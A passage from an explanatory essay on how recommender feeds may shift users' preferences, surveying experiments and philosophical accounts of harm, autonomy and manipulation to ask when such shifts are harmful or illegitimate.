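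Other results fit the explanation less well. The category at its centre barely changed, while games changed more. The researchers expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it should repeat old viewing patterns instead of rearranging 38 categories. But a habit of staying up later could also rearrange them if people watch more games and fewer news reports at 3 a.m. than at noon.

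The experiment is good evidence that one promoted clip can change users' behaviour and their feeds for weeks. It cannot show whether their tastes changed, because the researchers assumed θ was fixed and had only behaviour to compare it with. They did not ask users whether they enjoyed or regretted the extra hours.

### Four explanations for one log

In the earlier example, a viewer's feed went from 10% opera to 55% in six months. The viewer may have come to value opera more, but at least four other processes could have produced the same record.

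With anchoring, a "97% match" label leads the viewer to click on operas and rate them generously. If the labels were removed, the clicks and ratings would drop to their earlier levels.

With discovery, the viewer always had the taste and has only now learned of it. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer with fixed tastes who has to infer them from experience. The consumer's enjoyment of a bundle of goods is

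u = α + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + noise

where each x is the amount of a good in the bundle, each β is how much the consumer really likes that good, and α is a known starting level. The consumer estimates the βs from past bundles, as a statistician would fit a regression.

More experience doesn't necessarily improve these estimates. Suppose someone's true values are 3 for opera and 7 for dance, but they believe both are 5. They expect a programme with equal amounts of each to give them 10, and it does, so they can watch such programmes for years without correcting either mistake. Seeing opera and dance separately would reveal both errors. Della Lena and colleagues find that bundles built around already popular combinations slow learning the most, while bundles that break up familiar combinations speed it up. A platform could therefore steer someone's choices for a long time and leave them worse off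 without changing their tastes.

If the change is a habit, the viewer watches opera after dinner because repetition and autoplay have made it routine, although they enjoy it no more than they did at first. People can keep wanting something they no longer like much. Whether such a habit counts as a new preference depends on what one means by "preference".

With satiation, the viewer has turned to opera after tiring of cooking videos. Samsun Knight's 2026 article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* models tastes that rise with exposure, peak and then decline through over-familiarity. For example, the next cooking video might give the viewer 5 units of enjoyment, down from 9 at the peak, while a first opera would give 3 and a fourth would give 8. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next video, offers more cooking because 5 is greater than 3. The viewer watches it, so cooking looks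 like the right choice in the log.

In some of Knight's simulations, moderate prediction errors made consumers better off because they introduced variety, while larger errors made them worse off. The model is theoretical, but it complicates the case against influence. A system that planned further ahead would keep recommending opera until the viewer came to like it. That would be an induced preference shift, but the viewer might well prefer it to another year of cooking videos.

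### An experiment that would separate them

Telling these explanations apart requires random exposure, a period without the system, and measurements of preference taken outside it. The Netflix and short-video experiments had only random exposure, as did the rating experiments, which randomized the number participants saw.

Researchers could assign volunteers to three groups for several months. The first group's feed would include a lot of opera, the second's would include none, and the third's would include a handful of clips at the start, just enough for people to find out whether they liked it. Everyone would then stop using the app for a month. Participants would rate unlabelled clips on a separate site, without predicted ratings or like counts, and choose between real rewards such as opera tickets and a restaurant voucher. They would do this before the experiment, just before the break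 and just after it.

| Explanation | Expected result after the break |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | The groups rate unlabelled clips alike |
| Discovery | The heavy-exposure group likes opera more than the group that saw none, but no more than the group that sampled it |
| Habit | The groups choose alike elsewhere, and the heavy-exposure group resumes watching opera when the app returns |
| Satiation | Interest in cooking recovers and opera loses its advantage |
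| Changed taste | The heavy-exposure group likes opera more than both other groups |

The experiment needs the sampling group because without it a changed taste and a discovered one would look the same. The group's clips would have to present opera by itself, since the consumer described by Della Lena and colleagues learns little from mixtures. Even then, it would be hard to distinguish a person who needed thirty operas to discover an existing taste from one who acquired the taste along the way. Some real shifts would also fade during the month off, so the researchers would need to repeat the tests at several intervals.

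Luo and colleagues point out that a platform trains its recommender on data pooled from all its users, so the treated group's behaviour can alter the control group's feed and make the effect look smaller than it is. Training a separate model for each group would prevent this.

Part of the necessary data already exists for films. From March 2023 to May 2024, the recommendation site MovieLens asked users to predict how they would rate films they hadn't seen. GroupLens' *ml belief 2024 README* (2024) describes the public dataset, which also contains the users' ratings and the recommendations they received. Researchers can use it to check whether a recommendation is associated with a change in what people expect from a film, how they rate it after watching, or both. But users gave their predictions and ratings on MovieLens itself, so the dataset doesn't measure what they wanted when the site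 was not making suggestions.

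## Whether a changed preference can harm the person who has it

A good enough experiment could show that a feed gave someone a taste they would not otherwise have had. Whether the taste was bad for them is a separate question that depends on what makes a life go well.

Philosophers usually start from the comparative account of harm, on which an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If W stands for welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it, then

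harm = W(life without the event) − W(life with the event)

A changed preference harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and benefits them if it leaves them better off. A feed that slows someone's recovery from a gambling habit therefore harms them, even if they are doing better this year than last.

The formula doesn't specify what W measures. Many economists take W to measure preference satisfaction, so that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This works for most harms. The owner of a stolen bicycle wanted it before the theft and still wants it afterwards, so we can judge both of the lives being compared by the same preferences. But when an event changes what someone wants, their preferences differ between the two lives, so there is no common standard for comparing them.

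Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives scores for a person who is deciding whether to adopt a child.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences they have now, and would keep without a child | 12 | 8 |
| By the preferences they would have as a parent | 4 | 128 |

Each self prefers its own life. Adopting is a harm of 4 by the top row and a benefit of 124 by the bottom row, so whether it counts as a harm depends on which row is used. The same difficulty arises for a viewer who has come to love opera because of their feed.

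### The fox, the poet and the vampire

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fox to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have. He was arguing against the idea that a society does well if it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by being denied the grapes once it has stopped wanting them, even though it stopped only because it couldn't have them. Elster distinguished such cases from learning, in which someone tries a thing and stops liking it, and from deliberate efforts to want less, such as those the Stoics recommended.

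The comparative account handles the fable better if it treats the loss of the grapes and the change of preference as separate events. If the fox's welfare is 10 when it eats grapes it wants, −5 when it craves grapes it can't reach and 0 when it doesn't care, then losing access takes it from 10 to −5, and deciding that the grapes are sour brings it back to 0. The change of preference therefore benefits the fox, although the episode as a whole harms it by 10 points. Similarly, if a feed stops offering long articles and its readers stop missing them, any harm comes from withdrawing the articles, and the readers' contentment doesn't show that there was no harm.

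These scores assume that the fox ends up indifferent. If it came to love something within reach as much as it had loved grapes, it would have lost nothing according to a simple preference theory. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, asks whether it makes as much sense for people to adapt their desires to the world as to adapt the world to their desires. The answer seems to be yes under a theory in which only the match between the two matters.

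In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who in his youth wanted above all to be a poet. He no longer wants this, though nothing prevents him from pursuing it. When he was young, he wanted to become a poet even if he later lost interest. Many desires do depend on their own persistence. For example, someone who feels like a swim this afternoon doesn't want to swim if the mood passes. Parfit asked whether the old ambition gives the older man any reason to write poems, and thought most people would find that hard to believe. But if a desire no longer counts for anything once it is gone, anyone who can remove a desire can also remove the grounds for complaint.

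Another of Parfit's cases is more relevant to engagement. Someone offers to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure, and to supply it free every morning for the rest of your life. Each morning you would have a strong desire and satisfy it. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires, this would improve your life, but almost nobody would accept the offer. Parfit proposed counting only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. On that approach, a feed gets no credit for each craving it creates and then satisfies.

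Global preferences can change too, and the philosopher L. A. Paul made such changes famous in *Transformative Experience* (2014). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines the term as an experience that gives people knowledge they could not have had without it and also changes core features such as their preferences and life goals. Paul's best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but they can't explain why to a human. You can't give the life a score because you don't know what it is like. Their enthusiasm is little help, because they now have vampires' preferences.

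Paul proposes that people can choose such a life partly for revelation, to discover what it and its new preferences are like. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul accepts that such a choice may bring hardship or lower well-being. This advice is useful for prospective parents, who know that they face a decision, but users of a feed rarely know that they face one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that love can transform people little by little, even though neither a smile nor a first coffee is transformative by itself. A feed works in similarly small steps, so there may be no single moment when the viewer could have asked whether to become an opera lover.

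### Earlier and later preferences

If we judge a change by the person's earlier preferences, nobody can make it look better by manipulating what the person wants. But this standard also casts doubt on every enthusiasm the person didn't foresee. In Pettigrew's table, it counts adoption as a harm, even though the parent is delighted, because the person used to rank the child-free life slightly higher. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, objects to any theory that uses one fixed set of preferences to judge every life a person might lead. Such a theory loses the attraction of preference theories, which is that they adapt to what a person is like.

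Judging a change by the person's later preferences gives the opposite result and has a worse defect. Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman about Deborah, a woman with a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer around age forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad of her choice, but her future gladness is a bad reason to conceive now. Similarly, a recommender that made people like whatever it gave them would always pass a test based on later preferences.

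Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a more careful test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. A nudge passes if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". As Pettigrew explains it, this means the judgement they would make afterwards with full information, unlimited time to reflect and no errors of reasoning. A satisfied user's thumbs-up is therefore weak evidence of passing. Applying the test also requires first deciding which habits of thought are errors. For instance, whether a nudge towards a bigger pension passes depends on whether it is irrational to care much less about one's retirement than about the present.

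Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, divides nudges into three groups. Some help people satisfy clear preferences they already have, as when a search tool finds the film they had in mind. Others help people with self-control problems, as a bedtime reminder may. In the remaining cases, people would be content with either of two outcomes, or the nudge itself shapes the preferences by which they later judge it, as when a feed creates a love of opera.

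In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test has no unique answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy with their choice either way. The parent in the table approves of having adopted, but would also have approved of not adopting if they had made that choice. They think directly comparing welfare might settle such cases, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the two lives are comparable at all.

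### Where both selves agree

A cautious response is to declare a harm only when both selves agree that one life is worse. For the prospective parent this gives no verdict, which may be the honest result. But it can also give the wrong one. Pettigrew describes a second person, the Unhappy Parent:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences they have now, and would keep without a child | 120 | 128 |
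| By the preferences they would have as a parent | 8 | 12 |

The person ranks parenthood higher under either set of preferences, so the rule counts adoption as a benefit. But they give up a life they would have valued at 120 for one they value at 12. Adopting has lowered their opinion of everything, including the alternative.

Bykvist shows that the rule can also contradict itself. Imagine three possible lives, each of which would produce its own ranking:

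- In life A, the person ranks C first, then A, then B.
- In life B, they rank A first, then B, then C.
- In life C, they rank B first, then C, then A.

The selves in A and B both prefer A to B, those in B and C both prefer B to C, and those in C and A both prefer C to A. The rule therefore implies that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, even though each self's preferences are consistent.

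### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew's own answer treats a person as a group of selves at different times, on whose behalf the present self decides. The value of a life is a weighted average of what each self living in it thinks of it. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, the first prospective parent gets

parent: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

child-free: ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 12 = 12

and the Unhappy Parent gets

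parent: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

child-free: ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 120 = 120

So adoption is good for the first person and bad for the second, which fits most people's intuitions. Pettigrew calls a nudge legitimate only if these weighted values favour it both before and after the change, using the weights the person would give at each time.

People have some freedom in choosing the weights. Pettigrew thinks they must normally give every self some weight, except one whose values they find morally abhorrent, and may give less to a self they barely recognise. In the first case the choice hardly matters, because the future self's score for parenthood is as high as 128. With weight w on the future self, parenthood scores 8 + 120w, which exceeds 12 as soon as w is above 1/30. If the future self's score were 1,000, as it might be after a religious conversion, a weight of half a percent would be enough. Intense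 new preferences can thus outweigh the old ones even when the future self gets very little weight, which is awkward if the event being judged made those preferences intense.

The weights are also hard to discover, and many people have never settled on any. Pettigrew would then allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the person would have chosen weights that favour it. A platform with a billion users would have to estimate this from the choices of similar people. Pettigrew accepts such statistical evidence, but watch time alone would not provide it.

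Bykvist judges each possible life only by the preferences the person would have in it. *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* calls this view "diagonalism" because it compares the top-left cell of the table with the bottom-right one (Bykvist, 2022). On this view, the first parent gains, with 128 against 12, and the Unhappy Parent loses, with 12 against 120. The paper also applies the idea to periods within one life and links it to the common thought that nothing can be good for people at a time when they are indifferent to it.

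This gives a definite answer wherever the two scores are comparable, but that requires one self's 12 and another self's 128 to be in the same units. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. People do this for large differences, but the reply is less reassuring for the small ones that a feed might cause. The diagonal view also gives a high score to someone whose standards have collapsed, provided they adore what remains. Bykvist limits this problem by assuming that all the attitudes are equally rational, informed and autonomous, so something other than the scores has to exclude preferences produced by manipulation.

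Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, raises a different objection, that people sometimes care about their other selves' lives. A young person who loves grapes probably doesn't mind whether they will eat grapes at seventy. If they say they favour it, they are only imagining having the grapes now. Other attitudes do extend to the future, and Moreno sees no reason to ignore them when asking how well off someone is. Bykvist partly agrees. He thinks a writer who falls into a coma just before their great work is published has a better life because of the publication, though it doesn't make their time in the coma any better.

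This distinction helps in judging recommenders. Most tastes in entertainment resemble the taste for grapes, so someone who swaps cookery for opera has rarely let their earlier self down. Bykvist's example of an ideal, by contrast, is a wish to be honest and healthy in future, which still applies if one becomes dishonest and lazy. If a feed wore away that wish, the earlier self would have a complaint even if the later self were content.

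### Pleasure and objective goods

All these difficulties come from measuring welfare by preferences. Hedonists measure it by pleasure and pain instead, so a change in what someone wants matters only if it affects how they feel. If a viewer gets more pleasure from an hour of opera than from an hour of cookery, the opera is better for them, whichever they used to prefer. The familiar objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which would give its users any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to actually do things and have real friends. Hedonists also have no reason to object to a feed that replaces someone's ambitions with pleasant idleness, unless the pleasure runs out.

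Objective theories hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. They explain most directly why a contented gambler who has lost their savings is worse off. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms* recommends such an approach for digital design, based on the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. What someone does on a platform is only part of that, since a user who watches short videos every night may also have lost the ability to finish a book.

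But someone has to draw up the list of goods, and a company that did so would be overruling its users about their own lives. A list also doesn't help much with tastes. Bykvist points out that the original problem returns if two lives are equally worthwhile and preferences break the tie. Opera and cookery are plausibly such a case.

The case for calling a preference change a harm is strongest when it doesn't depend on which of these theories is right. Someone who has come to hate their own gambling, feels wretched and has lost their savings is worse off according to nearly all of them. A contented opera lover who has lost nothing else is worse off only when judged by their earlier preferences, which is too little to justify calling the change a harm.

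### The welfare case for recommenders

Recommender research usually avoids these choices. According to Khosrowi and Beck, the field's standard justification is that systems estimate users' preferences to recommend items that are good for them, where welfare is measured by preference satisfaction. They argue that this justification fails because researchers seldom say which preferences matter for welfare, and rely on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have undermined. They call for a joint research programme with other disciplines to supply the missing theory.

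The best reply is that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts. Satisfying those preferences can then be a coherent and worthwhile goal even though clicks are fallible evidence of them. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) responds to several objections to such theories, including that reconstructing people's informed preferences is not feasible.

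This reply works well for mistakes. If a misleading "97% match" label made someone choose a film, the choice is weak evidence of what they would want with better information. The reply works less well for changed preferences, because both the parent and the child-free person may be fully informed. As Bykvist argues, what people would want with all the facts still depends on their psychological make-up. So a feed that alters someone's character can also alter their informed preferences. Khosrowi and Beck's criticism still applies to these cases, and the reply shows at most that a coherent justification is possible when preferences don't change.

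*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) offers a constructive example of that easier case, for systems that suggest where to go and what to do. A trip to a restaurant takes time and money even if the meal is bad, so the paper defines welfare as the individual's net utility. It proposes that when a suggestion is likely to leave the user worse off, or its effect is unclear, the system should leave the choice to the user or suggest something safer. This measure of welfare is explicit, unlike that of most recommenders. But one dinner probably won't change a diner's tastes, whereas six months of recommendations may change a viewer's.

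### Wrongs without harm and harms without wrong

People can also have a complaint about how someone changed their preferences even when the change did them no harm. Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges a person into parenthood. The person had not decided how much weight to give their future self, but would have decided to stay child-free. Afterwards they are delighted. On one influential view, people are autonomous if, on reflection, they endorse both their goals and how they came to have them. The new parent may well endorse both, so Pettigrew concludes that the nudge need not violate autonomy in this sense.

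Pettigrew still thinks it wrong for a government to change its citizens' preferences, because it should not have the power to shape their goals, just as it should not put party propaganda into schools. Pettigrew suggests the same objection may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life. Whether a social network has that much power is debatable. It can't tax or imprison anyone, but it may choose much of what a person reads and watches each day. If the objection applies, a feed could wrong an opera lover whose life it had improved.

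The comparative account creates another gap between harm and wrong. Suppose two apps are each pushing the same person towards gambling, and either would have succeeded alone. The person would have been no better off without just one of the apps, so neither app, taken individually, harmed them. An experiment that removed one app and left the other would also find no effect. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. By that reasoning, neither company is excused by the fact that the other's app would have had the same effect.

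Harm can also occur without anyone acting wrongly. For example, a user might ask for videos about running, come to love the sport and ruin a knee at forty. Under the comparative account, the recommendations harmed the runner if the injury outweighs the years of enjoyment. Yet the app openly did what the user asked, and nobody could have predicted the injury. The company might reasonably add warnings about knees, but it shouldn't be accused of mistreating the user.

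A training score that tracked users' welfare could in principle reflect the runner's injury, but not a wrong that leaves welfare unchanged or raises it. A company that wants to avoid such wrongs has to restrict how its system may influence people, even when the influence would make them happier.

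## Which ways of changing a preference are legitimate

Someone can have grounds to complain about how they acquired a taste even if there is nothing wrong with the taste itself. In a series of essays that includes *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann describes someone who suspects they are missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for several weeks and gradually comes to love it. Someone else joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it too. Most people would object to the cult's methods, though both people end up loving jazz.

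A preference change is legitimate if it comes about in a way that meets some stated standard. Because such standards concern the process, a company could in principle apply one without first deciding which theory of welfare is right. Philosophers have proposed several, and their verdicts differ on quite ordinary cases. Take four people, with invented details:

- The opera viewer never asked for opera. The feed promoted it without saying so, because it raised watch time, and the viewer is now glad to love it.
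- The gambling viewer never asked for gambling and would once have hated the idea of becoming a gambler. In the second month they were betting, wished they didn't want to, and tried to stop. By the sixth month they are proud of it.
- The quitter already gambles and asks an AI assistant to help them stop wanting to.
- The X user switched on the algorithmic feed, followed some activists it showed them, and now cares more about crime and immigration. They knew that an algorithm chose the posts, but not that it showed more activists and far less news.

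### Endorsement and its history

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes desires to do things from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have some other desire. The important kind for Frankfurt is a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug to understand the addicts he treats, without wanting to act on it, has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

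Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it, but always gives in. The "wanton" addict has no view about which desire they should act on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would revive the craving if it faded. The unwilling addict can sensibly say that the craving is a force other than their own, because they have sided with the desire to abstain. The willing addict has made the craving their own. This suggests counting a new preference as legitimate if the person wants to be moved by it.

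But it isn't obvious why a second-order desire should have this authority. If its authority depends on a third-order desire, the third depends on a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. The philosopher Gary Watson called this arbitrary. Frankfurt later conceded that the idea had been "terribly obscure", according to Peeters in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

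A worse problem for judging recommenders is that where the commitment came from makes no difference to the test. The gambling viewer fails it in month two and passes it in month six, and all that happened in between was four more months of the same feed. Frankfurt did consider a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted. He compared the case to two people who each flick a separate switch for the same light and are each fully responsible for the light going on. In the same way, the addict and the person who addicted them may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. This is a good reply because it lets the gambling be the viewer's own without excusing the company, but we still need a different test for what the company did.

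According to the philosopher John Christman, a trait is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to have it, provided that nothing distorts their reflection. Alienation here means "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it", as quoted in a review of his book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

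An advantage of Christman's test is that it requires only that people not feel alienated from a desire, which is easier than approving of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that "identifying" with a desire can mean merely acknowledging it, in which case addicts identify with their addictions, or approving of it, in which case few people's faults are their own. An impatient person may dislike their impatience without wanting to disown it. The test can also distinguish between equally satisfied users. The opera viewer might not mind learning that the feed promoted opera to keep people watching, while the X user might be furious to learn something similar about activists.

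The obvious objection to this test is that people reflect with the same minds that the influence has altered. The standard reply is to disqualify reflection under distorting conditions. That works for drugs, exhaustion and threats because we can recognise them without knowing what the person ended up wanting. But a feed that slowly changes whom the gambling viewer admires leaves their memory and reasoning intact. Calling the new admiration a distortion assumes that the change was illegitimate, which the test was supposed to establish.

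Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* addresses another worry, that such tests require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The condition concerns how people would feel if they reflected, so nobody has to do the reflecting, and people don't count as unfree just because they lack introspection. But the condition is little use to a company that has only logs and surveys and must guess what its users would feel.

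### Asking first and staying in control

Ashton and Franklin, who want recommenders to learn users' meta-preferences, pay particular attention to those about how their preferences change. Some concern the result. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. Others concern the means, since people who welcome a change through study or experience may reject the same change if an outsider engineers it. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask that person first, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers before they buy a ticket. The system could also tell users what it has inferred about them. Someone classified as a fan of 1970s musicals could then say whether they recognise that taste or it only reflects an unusual week.

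The argument for using meta-preferences is that they change less easily than ordinary wants. Walking past a fast-food restaurant changes what you feel like eating, but probably not your wish to be healthy. The gambling viewer's earlier horror of gambling would have counted against recommending the streams from the first day, while the quitter's request counts in favour of a very large change in what they want.

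This proposal has practical problems. Researchers struggle to establish how a feed affected people even afterwards, so they cannot predict the effect of one clip, and nobody will answer a consent form before each of a hundred clips a day. A company could instead ask about broad directions every few months, but some people would still have no relevant meta-preference. The opera viewer had never thought about whether they would like to love opera, so they had neither permitted the change nor refused it.

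Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily a recommender could get around this standard by changing the meta-preferences themselves. Meta-preferences are relatively stable, which offers some protection over a week but much less over several years.

Ammann proposes a standard that applies throughout the change. A change is illegitimate to the extent that people can't determine its course themselves and correct it, for example by slowing, redirecting or stopping it. The concert-goer could have given up on jazz at any time, whereas the cult undermined its members' ability to leave. Ammann's "value change problem" is the task of building AI that neither causes illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevents legitimate ones.

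Ammann also describes a third jazz lover, who had no interest in jazz until a recommender showed them many videos about it. Ammann regards this change as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The essay on recommenders is harsher. It treats changes as illegitimate when they come from a firm's power to steer a whole population, because the people concerned took no active part. Neither judgement seems to fit every feed, because feeds differ in how much control they give viewers. A viewer has a good deal of control if they can see why a video appeared and can turn the topic off, but very little if the "not interested" button does nothing.

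A commenter raised a harder problem by comparing some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. The person quitting gambling might want a change like this, such as a block on betting sites that they can't lift at two in the morning. The change is hard to correct once it has started, yet it seems perfectly legitimate. One could reply that choosing the block is itself a way to determine the course of the change. Ammann concedes that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes mean forgoing good changes, but accepts this for fear of much worse results without it.

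### Hidden, unreasoned and misleading influence

Calling an influence manipulative usually means condemning it, so a definition of manipulation can serve as a test of legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes the main proposed definitions and the problems with each.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition is appealing because people can't weigh or resist an influence they can't detect. Feeds readily meet it. In the experiment that re-ranked X feeds by hostility, most participants didn't notice the change, even though they had installed the software that made it.

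However, much manipulation is open, such as nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions instead, but a teenager nagging for a new phone makes the intention plain. Ashton and Franklin likewise hold that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. If an app sent the gambling viewer twenty betting reminders a day, their being obvious would not make them any better.

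Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and the kind of subliminal advertising that probably never worked. But if bypassing reason includes every influence that isn't an argument, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a date count as manipulation too. Massimo Renzo's more careful version is that manipulators use people's reasoning while interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. People can still disagree about which reasons count, because someone's moral, prudential and immediate reasons can conflict.

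Robert Noggle's account, which treats manipulation as misleading people, suits recommenders better. It covers false beliefs, emotions that don't fit the situation, and attention to the wrong things, and directing attention is most of what a feed does. Suppose one gambling session in fifty ends in a large win, but half the clips in the feed show one because wins hold viewers so well. Although every clip is genuine, a viewer who generalises from them will overestimate the chance of a large win by a factor of 25.

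Nagging is again hard to classify, because it doesn't have to mislead anyone. Noggle now argues that pressure also works by causing a mistake, that of giving in against one's better judgement. It is unclear whether all pressure works this way.

Some philosophers think a ranking algorithm can't manipulate anybody because it doesn't intend to mislead. Others look for carelessness instead of intent. On Michael Klenk's view, a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals any reasons to the person. On a related proposal, designers are to blame if they took too little care to avoid manipulative results. Looking for carelessness seems the right approach to the gambling clips. If the company could have checked the proportion of wins, it can't excuse the clips by saying that nobody chose it.

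Even the quitter, who asked to change, can be manipulated. The encyclopedia discusses someone who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. Many people would forgive this but still think honest help would have been better. The same applies to an assistant that exaggerated the quitter's losses to prevent a relapse, since the quitter had agreed to lose the urge to gamble but not to be lied to.

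### Whether the undisturbed course has any authority

Some researchers prefer to compare people with how they would have turned out without the system. In a comment on Ammann's essay, one of them defends judging an AI's actions by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. This would limit how bad the effects can be, because it would stop a system from leading people into states of mind they would otherwise have condemned. The researcher concedes that it might also prevent good changes that only the system would have caused.

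This has some merit as a safeguard but is a weak standard of legitimacy, because life without the feed also contains advertisements, friends and luck, which also shape preferences. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared people exposed to advertising to someone assailed by demons that instil a passion for silk shirts one moment and chamber pots the next. The feed's misleading clips were no less misleading if such advertising would have made the gambling viewer start betting anyway. Someone who grew up where nobody listened to opera has a baseline without opera through no choice of their own.

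Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, draw on decades of psychology to argue that the self is always open to outside influence, sometimes from trivial features of a situation, so autonomy can't mean freedom from influence. They argue that recommenders are dangerous partly because of what they recommend, but more specifically because of their methods, such as exploiting cognitive weaknesses so that people act on motives they would have rejected with more time to think.

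Something always influences people, but that doesn't entitle companies to influence them as they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man on a crowded underground train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't excuse him for taking the opportunity to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

So the baseline is needed to work out what the feed changed, but it does little to settle whether the change was acceptable. The best moral argument for staying close to it is Pettigrew's argument about governments, that an organisation with great power over people should not choose their goals. That is a reason for the company to hold back, but it doesn't make the goals people would otherwise have had any more their own.

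### When the influence produces the approval

A strong enough influence also changes what people endorse, which weakens every test that relies on endorsement. Optimisation can make this worse. Suppose a company adds users' approval of their new habits to its training score. One version of its feed shows gambling streams, and 40% of the people who take up betting say they are happy about it. Another version adds videos that portray gamblers as bold and free, and 80% say they are happy. Training will favour the second version, even though nobody intended to manufacture approval. The company has created an incentive to influence the answers it was using as a check.

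The timing of the company's request for approval matters. If users approve a preference change in advance, the recommender's attempt to change that preference hasn't influenced their answer, though earlier influences have. The drawback is that they don't yet know what having the new preference is like. In L. A. Paul's example, someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't know what the new life is like, and someone who has never heard an opera is in a milder version of the same position. Requiring advance approval would also rule out most of the unplanned changes that people end up welcoming.

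People asked afterwards whether they approve of a change know what the new preference is like, but that preference may shape their answer. It is better to tell them everything about the method and then ask again. This will identify people like the X user, who may be content only because they don't know how the feed chose its posts. It can still miss people whose standards have changed, because disclosure only supplies missing information. A cult member who hears a full account of the cult's techniques may be grateful for them.

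Even so, answers given afterwards aren't worthless, and a refusal is more informative than an approval. Suppose that half of all viewers with a new habit would approve of it if their judgement were unaffected by the feed, and half would not. Of those who would approve, 95% say yes when asked. Of those who would not, 70% say yes anyway, because the feed has won them over. Then

P(would approve | says yes) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

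P(would not approve | says no) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%

The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever influence mostly pushes people towards approval. If someone wants to drop a habit that their feed has encouraged for months, the company should take that very seriously. It should give less weight to users saying they are pleased. It would help to ask users again after a month away from the feed, and to have someone outside the company describe the method to them.

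### Where the verdicts split

| Test | Opera viewer | Gambling viewer, month six | Quitter, with an honest assistant | X user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be moved by the new preference | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Would not repudiate it after learning its history | Passes | Disputed | Passes | Depends on their reaction |
| Earlier meta-preferences favoured it | No answer | Fails | Passes | No answer |
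| Could steer and stop the change | Partly | Fails | Passes | Mostly passes |
| Influence was not hidden | Fails | Fails | Passes | Partly |
| Influence did not mislead | Passes | Fails | Passes | Depends on the posts |

The quitter underwent a large, deliberate change and is the only one who passes every test, which is a strong reason not to measure illegitimacy by the size of a change. The gambling viewer clearly passes only one test, endorsement after the fact. Satisfaction surveys resemble that test most, so a company that relied on surveys would accept the worst of the four cases as legitimate.

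The one clear failure in the opera viewer's case is secrecy. The company could easily fix this by adding a note that it is testing opera in the feed and a button to stop the test. This would not change the viewer's taste for opera.

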